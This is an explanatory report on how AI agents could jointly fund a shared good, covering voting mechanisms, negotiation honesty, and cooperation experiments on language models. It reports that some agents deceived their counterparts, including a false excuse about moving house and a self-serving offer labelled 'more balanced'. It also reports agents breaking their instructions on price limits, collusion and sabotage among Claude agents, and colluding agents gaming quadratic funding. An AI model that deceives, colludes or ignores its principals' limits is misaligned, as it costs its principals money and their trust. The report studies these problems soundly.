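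Related voting rules have the same weakness. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) proves that splitting one holder's tokens among many digital wallets defeats a class of rules meant to limit the power of large holders, including those based on square roots. The paper adds that an attacker can automate the splitting and needs no accomplices. A principal that can copy an AI agent at almost no cost could do this easily, so a sponsor would have to check whom each agent acts for.

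Even reliable identity checks don't prevent collusion. Suppose two agents each have 8 credits and their own project. If each agent gives all its credits to its own project, each project receives 8 credits. If both agents instead split their credits equally between the two projects, each project receives (√4 + √4)² = 16 credits, so the agents double their funding without supporting anything new. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes a similar attack on quadratic voting, in which two colluding voters each increase their voting power by a factor of √2.

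### Rewarding contributions during training

All these schemes change what agents can earn without changing the agents themselves. A developer can also use rewards to change the agents. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a score rather than a payment, and a training program uses it to adjust a model's behavior.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, apply this to a sequential public goods game for language models, which they call MAC-SPGG. Three small models work on a task one after another. Each sees either the previous model's output or all the earlier ones, and the last output is the group's answer. A model could free ride by making little effort and relying on the others. Training therefore gives each model this reward:

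Reward = −cost + (ρ/*n*) × *C* + γ × (*c*/*B*) × *C* − *P* if *C* is below *B*

*C* is the score of the final answer, *c* is the score of the model's own output, *B* is the score the group has to reach, and *n* is the number of models. The second term is an equal share of the group's result. The third, which is new, is a bonus that grows with both the model's own score and the group's. The last term penalizes every model if the group falls short of *B*.

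Suppose *n* = 3, ρ = 3, γ = 1, *B* = 5 and *P* = 10. If a model spends 2 on an output that scores 4, and its group scores 8, it earns −2 + 8 + 6.4 = 12.4. If it spends only 0.5 on an output that scores 1, and the group's score drops to 4 as a result, it earns −0.5 + 4 + 0.8 − 10 = −5.7.

Liang and colleagues prove that if ρ, γ and *P* are large enough, the game has exactly one equilibrium in which every model's choice is best at each step. In it, every model contributes and the group reaches its target. Two assumptions weaken this result. The first is that every output has a positive score, on the grounds that a language model always produces something, which rules out contributing nothing. The second is that ρ/*n* is greater than the cost of raising a model's own score by one point. If each such point also added a point to the group's score, the effort would raise a model's own payoff even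 without the bonus, and there would be no dilemma to solve.

The measured results are better evidence that the training has an effect. The trained group combined Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and the much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B. It answered 95% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 92% for the best single model and 84% when the models voted. On general knowledge it scored 75%, compared with 70% for the best single model and 71% for voting. In one ordering of the three models, removing the reward scheme lowered the mathematics score from 93% to 79% and the general knowledge score from 78% to 72%.

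The order in which the models worked mattered even more. Mathematics scores ranged from 61% to 72% when the smallest model worked last, and were at least 90% when either of the others did.

Liang and colleagues say they aim to coordinate language models, and don't claim to solve the public goods problem in general. One developer controls all three models and can reward them however it likes. But the ten buying agents each have a different principal, and every principal would have to let its agent be trained to contribute. A principal could refuse and still read the register, so it would face the original dilemma when choosing how to train its agent.

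### Choosing a scheme for the register

The schemes put the cost and the risk on different parties.

| Scheme | Where the money comes from | Who bears the risk | What someone must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective incentive | A sponsor, unless the reward is cheap to provide | The sponsor, if the contributions turn out to be worthless | Which rewards the agents or their principals value |
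| Assurance contract | The agents that pledge | Nobody loses a pledge if the campaign fails | The cost of the good and a price the agents will accept |
| Refund bonus | The agents that pledge, with bonuses from the organiser | The organiser, if the campaign fails | The same, and how many pledges to require |
| Quadratic funding | The agents that give and a sponsor | The sponsor, if agents pose as several or collude | Which givers are really separate |
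| MAC-SPGG | The developer that trains the models | The developer | How to score each model's work |

Any of them could still pay for a register full of invented names unless part of the money is held back until somebody has checked the entries.

A refund bonus looks the most practical option for ten known buyers with similar needs. The organiser can name the agents in advance and require all ten to pledge, and the campaign doesn't need a large sponsor. The organiser could be one of the ten. It would pledge 6 credits and promise to pay 1 credit to each of the others that pledged if the campaign failed. It would net 14 credits if the campaign succeeded and owe at most 8 in bonuses if any agent refused.

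If a third of such campaigns failed, as they did with the early bonus in the laboratory, the organiser would still expect to gain at least 6.7 credits. An agent would expect to gain up to 9.7 credits if another agent took the risk instead, so a smaller free-rider problem remains over who makes the offer.

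## Honest negotiation between agents

The organiser needs to know roughly what the register is worth to each agent, both to keep the refund bonus cheap and to set cost shares that suit heavy and light traders. If the organiser asks, the agents have a reason not to answer honestly, because their principals sent them to get a good price and an agent that admits how much its principal would pay is likely to end up paying more.

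### Five norms of honesty

"Honest negotiation" can mean that agents say nothing false, that they don't mislead, that they reveal what a deal is worth to them, that they keep their promises, or that they make fair offers. An agent can follow one of these norms while breaking another, and some norms cost its principal more than others. For example, an agent might be bargaining over its share of the 60-credit cost of the all-or-nothing register, which is worth 20 credits to each of the ten agents.

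If the agent claims that the register is worth only 5 credits to its principal, the claim is false. A rule against false statements does little harm to the principal, because the agent can decline to answer. But silence can still reveal information. If agents that seldom trade readily say so, the others will guess that an agent that won't answer trades a lot.

The agent could also mislead without lying. It might truthfully say that its principal has bought nothing this month, leave out that the principal is on holiday, and let the others conclude that the principal seldom trades. This could win the same discount as the lie, so a principal who forbids misleading as well as lying gives up more than one who forbids only lying. A rule against misleading is also harder to enforce, because it depends on what the agent wanted the others to believe.

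If an agent reveals what the deal is worth, the others learn about the 20 credits and could ask for a share well above 6. A principal normally expects a negotiator to keep the deal's value private. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun et al., 2026) describes a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go as high as $1,000. The buyer's agent needs to know the ceiling to decide when to walk away, but a seller's agent that knew it would ask for more.

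In the batch-by-batch register, an agent that promises a contribution during the talks and doesn't make it afterwards saves its principal 4 credits. But other agents will make deals with a reliable partner that they wouldn't make with anyone else, so even a selfish principal might want its agent to keep its word.

Fairness is about the terms of a deal, and an honest agent can still offer unfair ones. For example, an agent that offers 1 credit towards the register and refuses to discuss it further hasn't lied, misled anyone or broken a promise. A liar might also propose fair terms, such as equal shares. A principal that insists on fair offers gives up money whenever its agent could have got more.

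### Why bargainers hide what a deal is worth

Suppose agent A wants to pay agent B to take over its complaint checks for a year. The service is worth between 0 and 100 credits to A and would cost B between 0 and 100 credits to provide, with every amount equally likely. Each agent knows only its own figure. They write down their prices at the same time. If A's offer is at least as high as B's asking price, they trade halfway between the two prices. Otherwise, there is no deal.

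If the service is worth 60 to A and costs B 40, two honest agents trade at the midpoint, 50, and gain 10 each. But A doesn't know B's cost, and it can gain more by understating what the service is worth to it. If B always asks for its true cost, A gains 9 credits on average by offering 60 and 12 by offering 40. The lower offer means fewer trades, but A pays less in each one.

B has the same reason to overstate its cost. In one equilibrium, A offers two-thirds of its value plus 8.3 credits, and B asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 25. With a value of 60 and a cost of 40, A offers 48.3 and B asks for 51.7, so they miss a deal that would have gained them 20 credits in total. They trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. The possible gains average 16.7 credits per negotiation, and the bluffing agents get 14.1, about 84%. They miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are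 the deals with the least to gain.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this kind of bargaining in 1983. In the same year, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that changing the rules can't fully solve the problem. Their theorem applies when the two values are private and independent and neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. No rule can then meet four conditions at once:

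- the agents trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost;
- each agent does best by telling the truth;
- neither agent expects to lose by taking part;
- nobody outside the deal has to put in money.

A rule that makes honesty the best strategy shows why. When the agents trade, A pays B's stated cost and B receives A's stated value, so neither can improve its own price by lying. If A's value is 60 and B's cost is 40, A pays 40 and B receives 60. Each gains 20, but the trade creates only 20 in total, so a sponsor must supply the other 20. The subsidy would average 16.7 credits per negotiation, as much as the trades create. Any other rule that meets the first three conditions would need at least as large an average subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that no unsubsidised rule can beat 84% of the possible gains in this example.

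The theorem assumes that agents lie when lying benefits them. Two agents that always told the truth would get all the possible gains under the simple midpoint rule. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem as background to its finding that even the strongest AI negotiators leave some gains unrealised.

### Understating the value of a public good

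Bluffing is usually safer in a large group that is paying for a public good than in a trade, where an agent that bluffs too hard loses the deal. Suppose the ten agents split the register's 60-credit cost in proportion to the value each reports. If they all truthfully report 20, each pays 6. If one reports 10, the reports still add up to 190, so the register goes ahead and that agent pays only 3.2. But if all ten report 5, the reports add up to 50, so the organiser concludes that the register isn't worth building, and each agent loses the 14 credits it would have gained if all had been truthful.

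Fixed cost shares prevent agents from lowering their payments by understating how much they value a project, but create new reasons to lie. Suppose a smaller register costs 60 credits, split equally among three agents who value it at 32, 25 and 10 credits. These values total 67, so the register is worth building. Agents 1 and 2 value it at more than their 20-credit shares, so they would claim that it is worth thousands to get it built. Agent 3 values it at less than its share, so it would claim that the register is worth nothing.

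The pivot mechanism, which Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, makes honesty a dominant strategy by charging an agent for the effect of its report on the others. The organiser subtracts each agent's share of the cost from its reported value and builds the register if the results add up to zero or more. It then repeats the sum, leaving out one agent at a time. If leaving an agent out would change the decision, that agent is pivotal and pays a charge equal to what the others lose because of it.

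| Agent | Value | Value minus share | Sum for the other two | Charge | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 12 | −5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 25 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | −10 | 17 | 0 | −10 |

Only agent 1 is pivotal. Agents 2 and 3 together would be 5 credits better off without the register, so agent 1 pays 5 on top of its share of 20. It can't lower that charge by changing its report, because the charge depends only on what the other two reported. If it reported less than 25, it would avoid the charge but lose the register, which leaves it 7 credits better off. Agent 3 can't profit by lying either. To block the register, it would have to report less than 3, and it would then pay a charge of 17 to avoid a loss of 10.

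The three agents can't keep the 5 credits that agent 1 pays without giving one of them a reason to misreport its value. If agents 2 and 3 split the charge, each would get 2.5 credits. But if agent 3 then reported a value of 5 instead of 10, the register would still go ahead, agent 1's charge would double to 10, and agent 3 would receive 5. The money therefore has to go to somebody outside the group, so the group loses 5 of the 7 credits that the register creates.

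Agent 3 also ends up 10 credits worse off than with no register, so it would refuse to take part if it could. The other two value the register at only 57 credits between them and wouldn't build it without agent 3's share. Agents 1 and 2 could also collude. If agent 2 reported 31 instead of 25, at no cost to itself, agent 1 would no longer be pivotal, and the two could split the 5 credits saved.

With better public information, the organiser would rely less on agents reporting honestly. If the marketplace published how much each agent buys, the organiser might set shares of 28, 23 and 9. Each agent would then gain from the register, and none would be pivotal, so nobody would pay a charge. This works only if the shares depend on records the agents can't easily manipulate, not on what they report.

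### Honest and obedient mechanisms

The pivot mechanism also assumes that somebody can make the agents pay. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies groups that cannot force or pay their members to act. An organiser can only collect reports from the members and recommend who should do the work. The paper calls a mechanism honest and obedient if members do best by reporting truthfully and then following the recommendation.

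In their main example, rescaled here to credits, three of ten agents must work to produce a good worth 20 credits to each of the ten. The work costs an agent between 0 and 40 credits, and only that agent knows its cost. The organiser could draw three names at random. Each agent has a 30% chance of being drawn, so its expected cost is at most 12 credits, and all ten would accept the draw in advance if the good would not be produced otherwise. But an agent whose cost is 30 would refuse to work once drawn, because the good is worth only 20 to it.

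Battaglini and Palfrey therefore propose a volunteer-based organisation. The organiser asks who is willing to work. If at least three people volunteer, the organiser picks three of them at random to do the work. If fewer volunteer, nobody works. The three who are picked will do the work because each knows that the other two will and that the good depends on all of them.

If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 40, agents with costs below about 10 volunteer, and the group succeeds about half the time. Agents with costs between 10 and 20 stay out, even though the good is worth more to them than the work would cost, because somebody else would often have done the work anyway. This is still a large improvement over having no organiser. Each agent would then have to start work without knowing whether two others would join it, and in the only symmetric equilibrium nobody starts.

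Agents that kept their promises could do better still. All ten would agree to a random draw, the three chosen would do the work, and the group would succeed every time without any agent revealing its cost. In this case, keeping promises is a good substitute for honesty about value, though agents would still be tempted to stay out of the draw altogether.

Whether a large group of *n* agents succeeds depends on how fast the number of workers it needs grows compared with *n*^(2/3). At that rate, a group eight times as large needs about four times as many workers. If the number grows more slowly, success becomes almost certain as the group grows, even without an organiser. If it grows faster, the chance of success approaches zero, even with the best honest and obedient mechanism. The decline is slow, however, and Battaglini and Palfrey find that volunteer organisations can remain effective with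 thousands of members. They conclude that groups the size of a nation need somebody with the power to enforce compliance.

### What AI agents do when they bargain

AI agents now bargain well enough for these problems to matter. *PieArena* (2026) found that the leading language models negotiate at the level of MBA students, based on 167 sessions between people at an elite business school and more than 25,000 negotiations by models.

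The best evidence from trades in real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude briefly interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting the employees again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

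Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku, in another run, sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

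Instructions about how to bargain mattered less. Some people told their agents to bargain hard, while one wanted to seem "nice and not a haggler" because they would be dealing with co-workers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

The experiment didn't measure lying, but some exchanges are relevant to the five norms. The agent that bought the bicycle for $65 had said in its first message that it could spend up to $100, which a careful negotiator would keep private. Another agent, arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, falsely explained a delay by saying that it had been busy moving house, though it gained nothing by saying so. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a person. A rule against lying for profit wouldn't prevent this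 kind of falsehood.

An honest agent can also report the wrong value because it doesn't know what its principal wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them after a five-minute chat about their reading. When the agents ranked ten books for their principals, they agreed with the principals' own rankings on 61% of pairs, while guessing would get 50%. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people, not because they traded badly. The pivot mechanism would have the same problem. If the register were worth only 2 credits to agent 3's principal, but the agent sincerely reported 10, the true total would be 59 and the group would build something that cost more than it was worth.

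### Does bluffing pay?

Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 simulated negotiations among five models from 2025, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every model. Each agent had a private price limit, and the pair had up to ten rounds to agree on a price. A worthwhile deal existed in two-thirds of the negotiations.

OpenAI's o3 did best as both buyer and seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, but it came down quickly enough to close the deal. It captured 77% of the available gains as a seller and still reached agreement in 95.6% of the cases where a deal was worthwhile. Although Gemini 2.5 Flash gave ground fastest as a buyer, it closed the fewest deals (86.4%) and kept only 24.3% of the gains.

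These agents missed far fewer worthwhile deals than the 44% in the midpoint example, but the comparison is loose because they could revise their offers over several rounds and the gap between the two sides' limits was often wide. Their prompt recommended aggressive opening offers, so the results show how well the models carried out that strategy, not whether they would have chosen it. o3's success is evidence against revealing one's limit and conceding quickly, but it doesn't show that false statements help, since a high opening offer is not a lie.

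### When everybody knows what a deal is worth

If hiding values causes waste, disclosing them should reduce it. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with ten models, including several released in 2026. In one test, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. The test matched the highest bidder with the seller asking the least, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid covered the asking price. In one version, the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they knew everyone's exact values and costs. The table shows the percentage of the possible gains the agents achieved.

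| Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

Each side could see from the exact figures how far it could push the other. If a seller with a cost of 40 knows that the buyer would pay 80, it might ask for 75, while the buyer, knowing the cost, might offer 45. They then fail to make a deal that both want. With full disclosure, sellers built on each of the ten models asked for more above their costs, and buyers built on nine of them offered less. Pairs of different models also did worse with full disclosure in all six combinations that the researchers tried.

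In a second test, two agents exchanged goods from their stocks, and exact values sometimes helped. With only two kinds of goods, exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's joint gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds, exact values helped nine of the ten models, presumably because good exchanges were harder to find. GPT-5.1's joint gains, for example, rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

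Disclosure can also lead to more agreements but less equal ones. When two GPT-5.1 agents bargained over one item and could send four messages in total, disclosing exact values raised their agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%. But the average score for how evenly they split the gains, where 1 is an equal split, fell from 0.84 to 0.24, roughly the score of a 94–6 split. With only two messages, the agent that made the offer took almost all the gains.

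The experimenters disclosed the values in all these tests, so the results don't show what happens when agents choose to reveal them. But they weaken the case for making every agent publish what the register is worth to it. Ten agents that knew one another's limits might spend the talks arguing over who could afford to pay more.

Giving the figures to a neutral intermediary looks more promising. Erdogan and colleagues gave exact values to an intermediary that proposed exchanges to maximise total gains, and the agents only had to accept or refuse. The results were close to the best possible. However, a real intermediary would have to ask the agents for their values, which would give them the same reasons to lie that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified.

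### Honesty between agents of unequal skill

A principal whose agent negotiates well has little reason to want values disclosed. As a seller, o3 took 67.7% of the gains when it bargained with a copy of itself and 88.4% when the buyer was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's.

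Weak agents can accept deals that lose money. When no worthwhile deal existed, GPT-4.1 sellers facing o3 sold below their limit 11.5% of the time, although their instructions forbade it. Stanford HAI gives the example of an agent that spent $900 on a phone for a buyer who had hoped to pay $500.

A norm that relies on victims to report violations won't work well if the victims think they were treated fairly, and principals who lose out may think so. In Project Deal, people rated the fairness of deals made by Opus and Haiku almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them.

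Skilled agents can also help keep negotiations honest, because they are harder to mislead with claims that a weaker agent might accept. Erdogan and colleagues describe a GPT-5.1 agent that called its counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised the agent's own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they settled on more even terms. In another negotiation, GPT-5.1 claimed that no exchange could benefit both sides. A Gemini agent challenged this and secured the best exchange available.

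Repeated dealing gives agents a reason to be honest. In the midpoint example, each agent gains an average of 8.3 credits per deal if both are honest and 7.0 if both bluff. An agent that bluffs an honest partner gains 11.1. If the partner responds by bluffing in every later deal, the first bluffer gains 2.8 credits once and then loses 1.3 per deal, compared with staying honest. Honesty therefore earns more if the two expect to negotiate at least three more times. Agents that buy on the same marketplaces every day should easily meet that condition.

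But the partner has to notice the bluff, and it never sees what the service was worth to the other agent. A low offer from a bluffer looks like a low offer from an agent with little to spend. Reputation has the same limitation. Other agents can hold it against an agent if it breaks a promise or makes a claim about its trading volume that the marketplace's records contradict, but they can rarely prove that it understated what a service was worth to it. Norms against broken promises and checkable falsehoods are therefore much more likely to survive than a norm that agents reveal what a deal is worth to them.

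Rules under which no agent can gain by lying would help weaker agents most, since such rules leave little for a clever negotiator to exploit. An agent needs no bargaining skill to report its value to the pivot mechanism or to tell an organiser whether it will volunteer. The principals of stronger agents might prefer to haggle, but haggling can leave them without a register.

A company that supplies the agents on both sides of a negotiation could try to train them to be honest with one another. It has a commercial reason to do so, because a bluff only moves money between its customers and sometimes destroys a deal. Using the same model on both sides isn't enough, though. When copies of Claude Opus 5.5 traded only with one another in the auctions, they lost more than a third of the possible gains under full disclosure. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026)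 also reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents.

Agents trained to be truthful would also need a way to recognise one another, or they would reveal their limits to agents that bluff. Principals could still choose agents that bargain harder. When Bergemann and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on transcripts of another model's bargaining, the trained models' share of the gains roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. A principal that cared mainly about price might accept fewer deals in return for better terms.

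## Ways to make agreements hold

Suppose the talks succeed and all ten agents promise to contribute to the batch-by-batch register. Any one of them could still net 18 credits instead of 14 if it alone broke its promise, so the agreement will hold only if a breach costs the agent more than 4 credits. That cost could come from how other agents later treat the agent that broke its promise, from a third party that acts for all ten, or from a fine.

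### Repetition

If the agents add to the register every week, each can threaten to stop for good once any agent fails to contribute, a strategy known as a grim trigger. If they all follow it, an agent that breaks its promise nets 18 credits that week and nothing afterwards. If δ is the chance that another week follows, an agent that keeps its promise can expect 14 + 14δ + 14δ² + …, which adds up to 14/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise therefore earns at least as much as breaking it when δ is at least 2/9, or about 22%.

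A milder threat also works. If everyone stops for one week and then resumes, an agent that breaks its promise gains 4 credits, then loses 14 with probability δ, so δ has to be at least 2/7, or about 29%, to deter it.

The agents must not know which week will be the last. If they did, none of them would have a reason to contribute in that week. The threat to stop contributing would then deter no one the week before, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier week, back to the first.

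Repeated interaction does more to make agreements hold in trade between two agents than in an open register. A cheated buyer can stop dealing with the cheat, but nobody can shut a free rider out of the register. The other nine agents can punish a free rider only by giving up the 12 credits each would still net without its help.

Accidents also cause substantial losses. If each agent accidentally misses 1% of its contributions, there is a 10% chance each week that at least one agent will miss. A grim trigger would then end the register after about ten weeks on average, while with a one-week pause after each miss, the agents would lose about one week in eleven.

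### Reputation

Reputation extends the threat to agents that may never meet again. Suppose a market has thousands of buying agents and each week draws ten at random to maintain the register. Every agent starts in good standing. A group contributes only if all ten members are in good standing, and an agent that fails to contribute in such a group permanently loses its good standing. An agent that cheats once gains nothing from later groups, so the threshold is again 2/9.

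This works only if the records show why an agent didn't contribute. An agent that held back because a partner was in bad standing has followed the rule, but it looks like a free rider if the record covers only its own actions. Including its partners' earlier actions makes it possible to tell the two apart, but the record is then harder to interpret.

If 5% of agents are in bad standing, about 40% of randomly drawn groups will include at least one and produce nothing. An agent could escape its record by returning under a new name. If new names were free, it could cheat every week and net 18 credits each time. To deter this, a new name would have to cost more than 4 credits.

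### Mediation

A mediator is a third party that publishes a plan and acts on it for the agents that delegate their decision. In the register, the plan could be to contribute for all ten agents if all ten delegate, and for none of them otherwise. If the other nine delegate, an agent nets 14 credits by delegating and nothing by staying out. If any other agent stays out, delegating has the same result as not contributing. An agent therefore never does worse by delegating, and it can't break its promise afterward because the mediator makes the contribution.

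The plan has to require all ten agents to take part, because otherwise an agent could stay out and net 18. A mediator can stop nine agents from going ahead without the tenth, which a minimum participation rule can't do. This works only if nobody can change the mediator's plan and the nine can't hand their decisions to another mediator.

### Contracts

The agents could also sign a contract under which anyone who doesn't contribute pays a fine of 5 credits, split equally among the other nine. If the other nine contribute, an agent nets 14 credits by contributing and 18 − 5 = 13 by not contributing. Contributing leaves it 1 credit better off whatever the others do, so it is the dominant strategy. Any fine above 4 credits makes contributing dominant, and if all ten agents then contribute, nobody pays the fine.

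The contract should take effect only if all ten agents sign. Otherwise, an agent could refuse to sign and net 18 while the others contributed. A contract can penalise only the failures it describes, so an agent might still meet its terms with worthless entries.

### A theorem about all four mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *CoopEval* that, for any outcome every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, each of the four mechanisms has an equilibrium with the same payoffs as that outcome. For repetition and reputation, another round has to be likely enough, and reputation also needs the fuller kind of record. The threats in these equilibria are credible because, if a player breaks the agreement, each player does best to carry out its part of the threat as long as the others do too.

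In the register, all ten agents prefer full contribution to the equilibrium in which nobody contributes, so each mechanism can sustain full contribution. But the theorem also covers an outcome in which four agents contribute and net 2 credits each while six free-ride and net 8 each, because all ten prefer that to nobody contributing. Bad equilibria also remain possible. If every agent expects the others to reject the contract and never contribute, none gains by behaving differently.

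### Testing the mechanisms on language models

Tewolde and colleagues then tested which of these mechanisms language models can actually use. They chose four social dilemmas:

- **The prisoner's dilemma**, with two players.
- **A public goods game** with three players. Each has 1 point to keep or contribute, and the players share 1.5 times the total contributed.
- **The traveller's dilemma**, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 2 more than the lower price and the other earns 2 less than it, so each wants to undercut the other.
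- **A trust game**, in which one player decides whether to invest more with the other, who decides whether to share the returns.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the results of the last three rounds. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or a contract, and all the models voted for the proposals they approved of. Each model then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or, in the contract condition, whether to sign the winning contract.

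A score of 0 means the players earned what they would have if everyone had defected, and 1 means they earned what they would have if everyone had cooperated. The middle column shows the payoffs from the public goods game, converted to this scale.

| Mechanism | All four games | Public goods game | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.03 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.33 | 0.992 |
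| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | 0.17 | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | 0.10 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.47 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.88 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned first. Repetition worked much less well in the public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma, where it scored 0.77. One likely reason is that a player in a larger group can't punish a free rider without also hurting the players that contributed.

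Reputation fell furthest short of expectations. The fuller record, which the theorem requires, gave worse results than the simple one. The models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Under reputation, raising the chance of another round tended to reduce cooperation, although in theory it should increase it.

Mediation worked less well because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when the mediator's plan was good. This would be a bigger problem in a larger coalition. If each of the ten buying agents independently delegated in 90% of weeks, all ten would delegate in only 35% of weeks, and the register's mediator would do nothing in the rest.

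The models were good at designing contracts. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts ensured that a player never lost by contributing. But contracts also let some models profit at others' expense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points in that game, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. The averages varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

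The last column of the table comes from a simulation of selection, in which models that earn more become more common. Principals might cause similar selection by switching to agents that earn more. Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, selection favoured cooperation and raised the scores to at least 0.99. Claude's losses under contracts mostly disappeared as GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which sometimes defected, became rarer.

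Tewolde stresses in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the ranking applies only to these versions of the mechanisms. Mediation and contracts may have done well because the models could propose designs and vote on them, and reputation may have done badly because the models had no way to agree on how to interpret a record. The games had at most three players, and the models' only goal was to score points. The experiment also carried out every contract automatically, so the score of 0.801 depends on somebody always being able to collect the fine.

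### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents can also make their promises credible by showing one another their code. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept of program equilibrium. Each principal submits a program that can read the other programs before it acts, and in equilibrium no principal gains by replacing its own. All ten buying agents could run a program that contributes only if the other nine programs are identical to it, and each would net 14 credits. A principal that substituted a free-riding program would net nothing, because the other nine would not contribute.

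Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out how fragile this is. Changing a comment in the code breaks the match, even though it doesn't affect what the program does. Programs written in different languages never match. One developer's harmless update would therefore cost every agent 14 credits. The agents could keep a list of approved programs, but somebody would have to update it after every change.

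An agent could instead simulate another agent's program to see what it would do. If both agents do this, each simulation starts another and neither finishes. To prevent this, each program can contribute without simulating with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its choice. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 steps on average, and every program in the chain copies the final contribution. Against a program that never contributes, such a program would contribute only 5% of the time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) analyses programs of this kind.

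*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical proof instead. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though they seem likely to get stuck because each needs to prove that the other will cooperate. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all got this wrong at first.

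Löb's theorem explains why two FairBots cooperate. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can prove this conditional from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate, so each FairBot finds the proof it is searching for.

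FairBot works with programs written in other languages, and no program can exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements. The original version had no limit on proof length. Critch showed that two FairBots still cooperate when their proof searches have a fixed length limit, provided it is high enough.

Small changes to such programs can have surprising effects, as *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) warned. One variant of FairBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the length-limited FairBot exploits this variant, although the two sound about equally fair. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and turns any proof into another of the same length.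 The two programs must therefore make opposite choices, and since FairBot can't be exploited, it must be the one that defects.

Proofs about real software are much harder to find. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's code, the top finishers ignored their opponents' code because analysing it was so unreliable. Language models may make such analysis easier because they can estimate what a program will do without a formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them this way.

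Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. With descriptive names and comments removed from the programs, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Newer models would presumably do better, but small errors add up in a coalition. In a coalition of ten, an agent that read each program with 88% accuracy would judge all nine others correctly only about 32% of the time, if its errors were independent.

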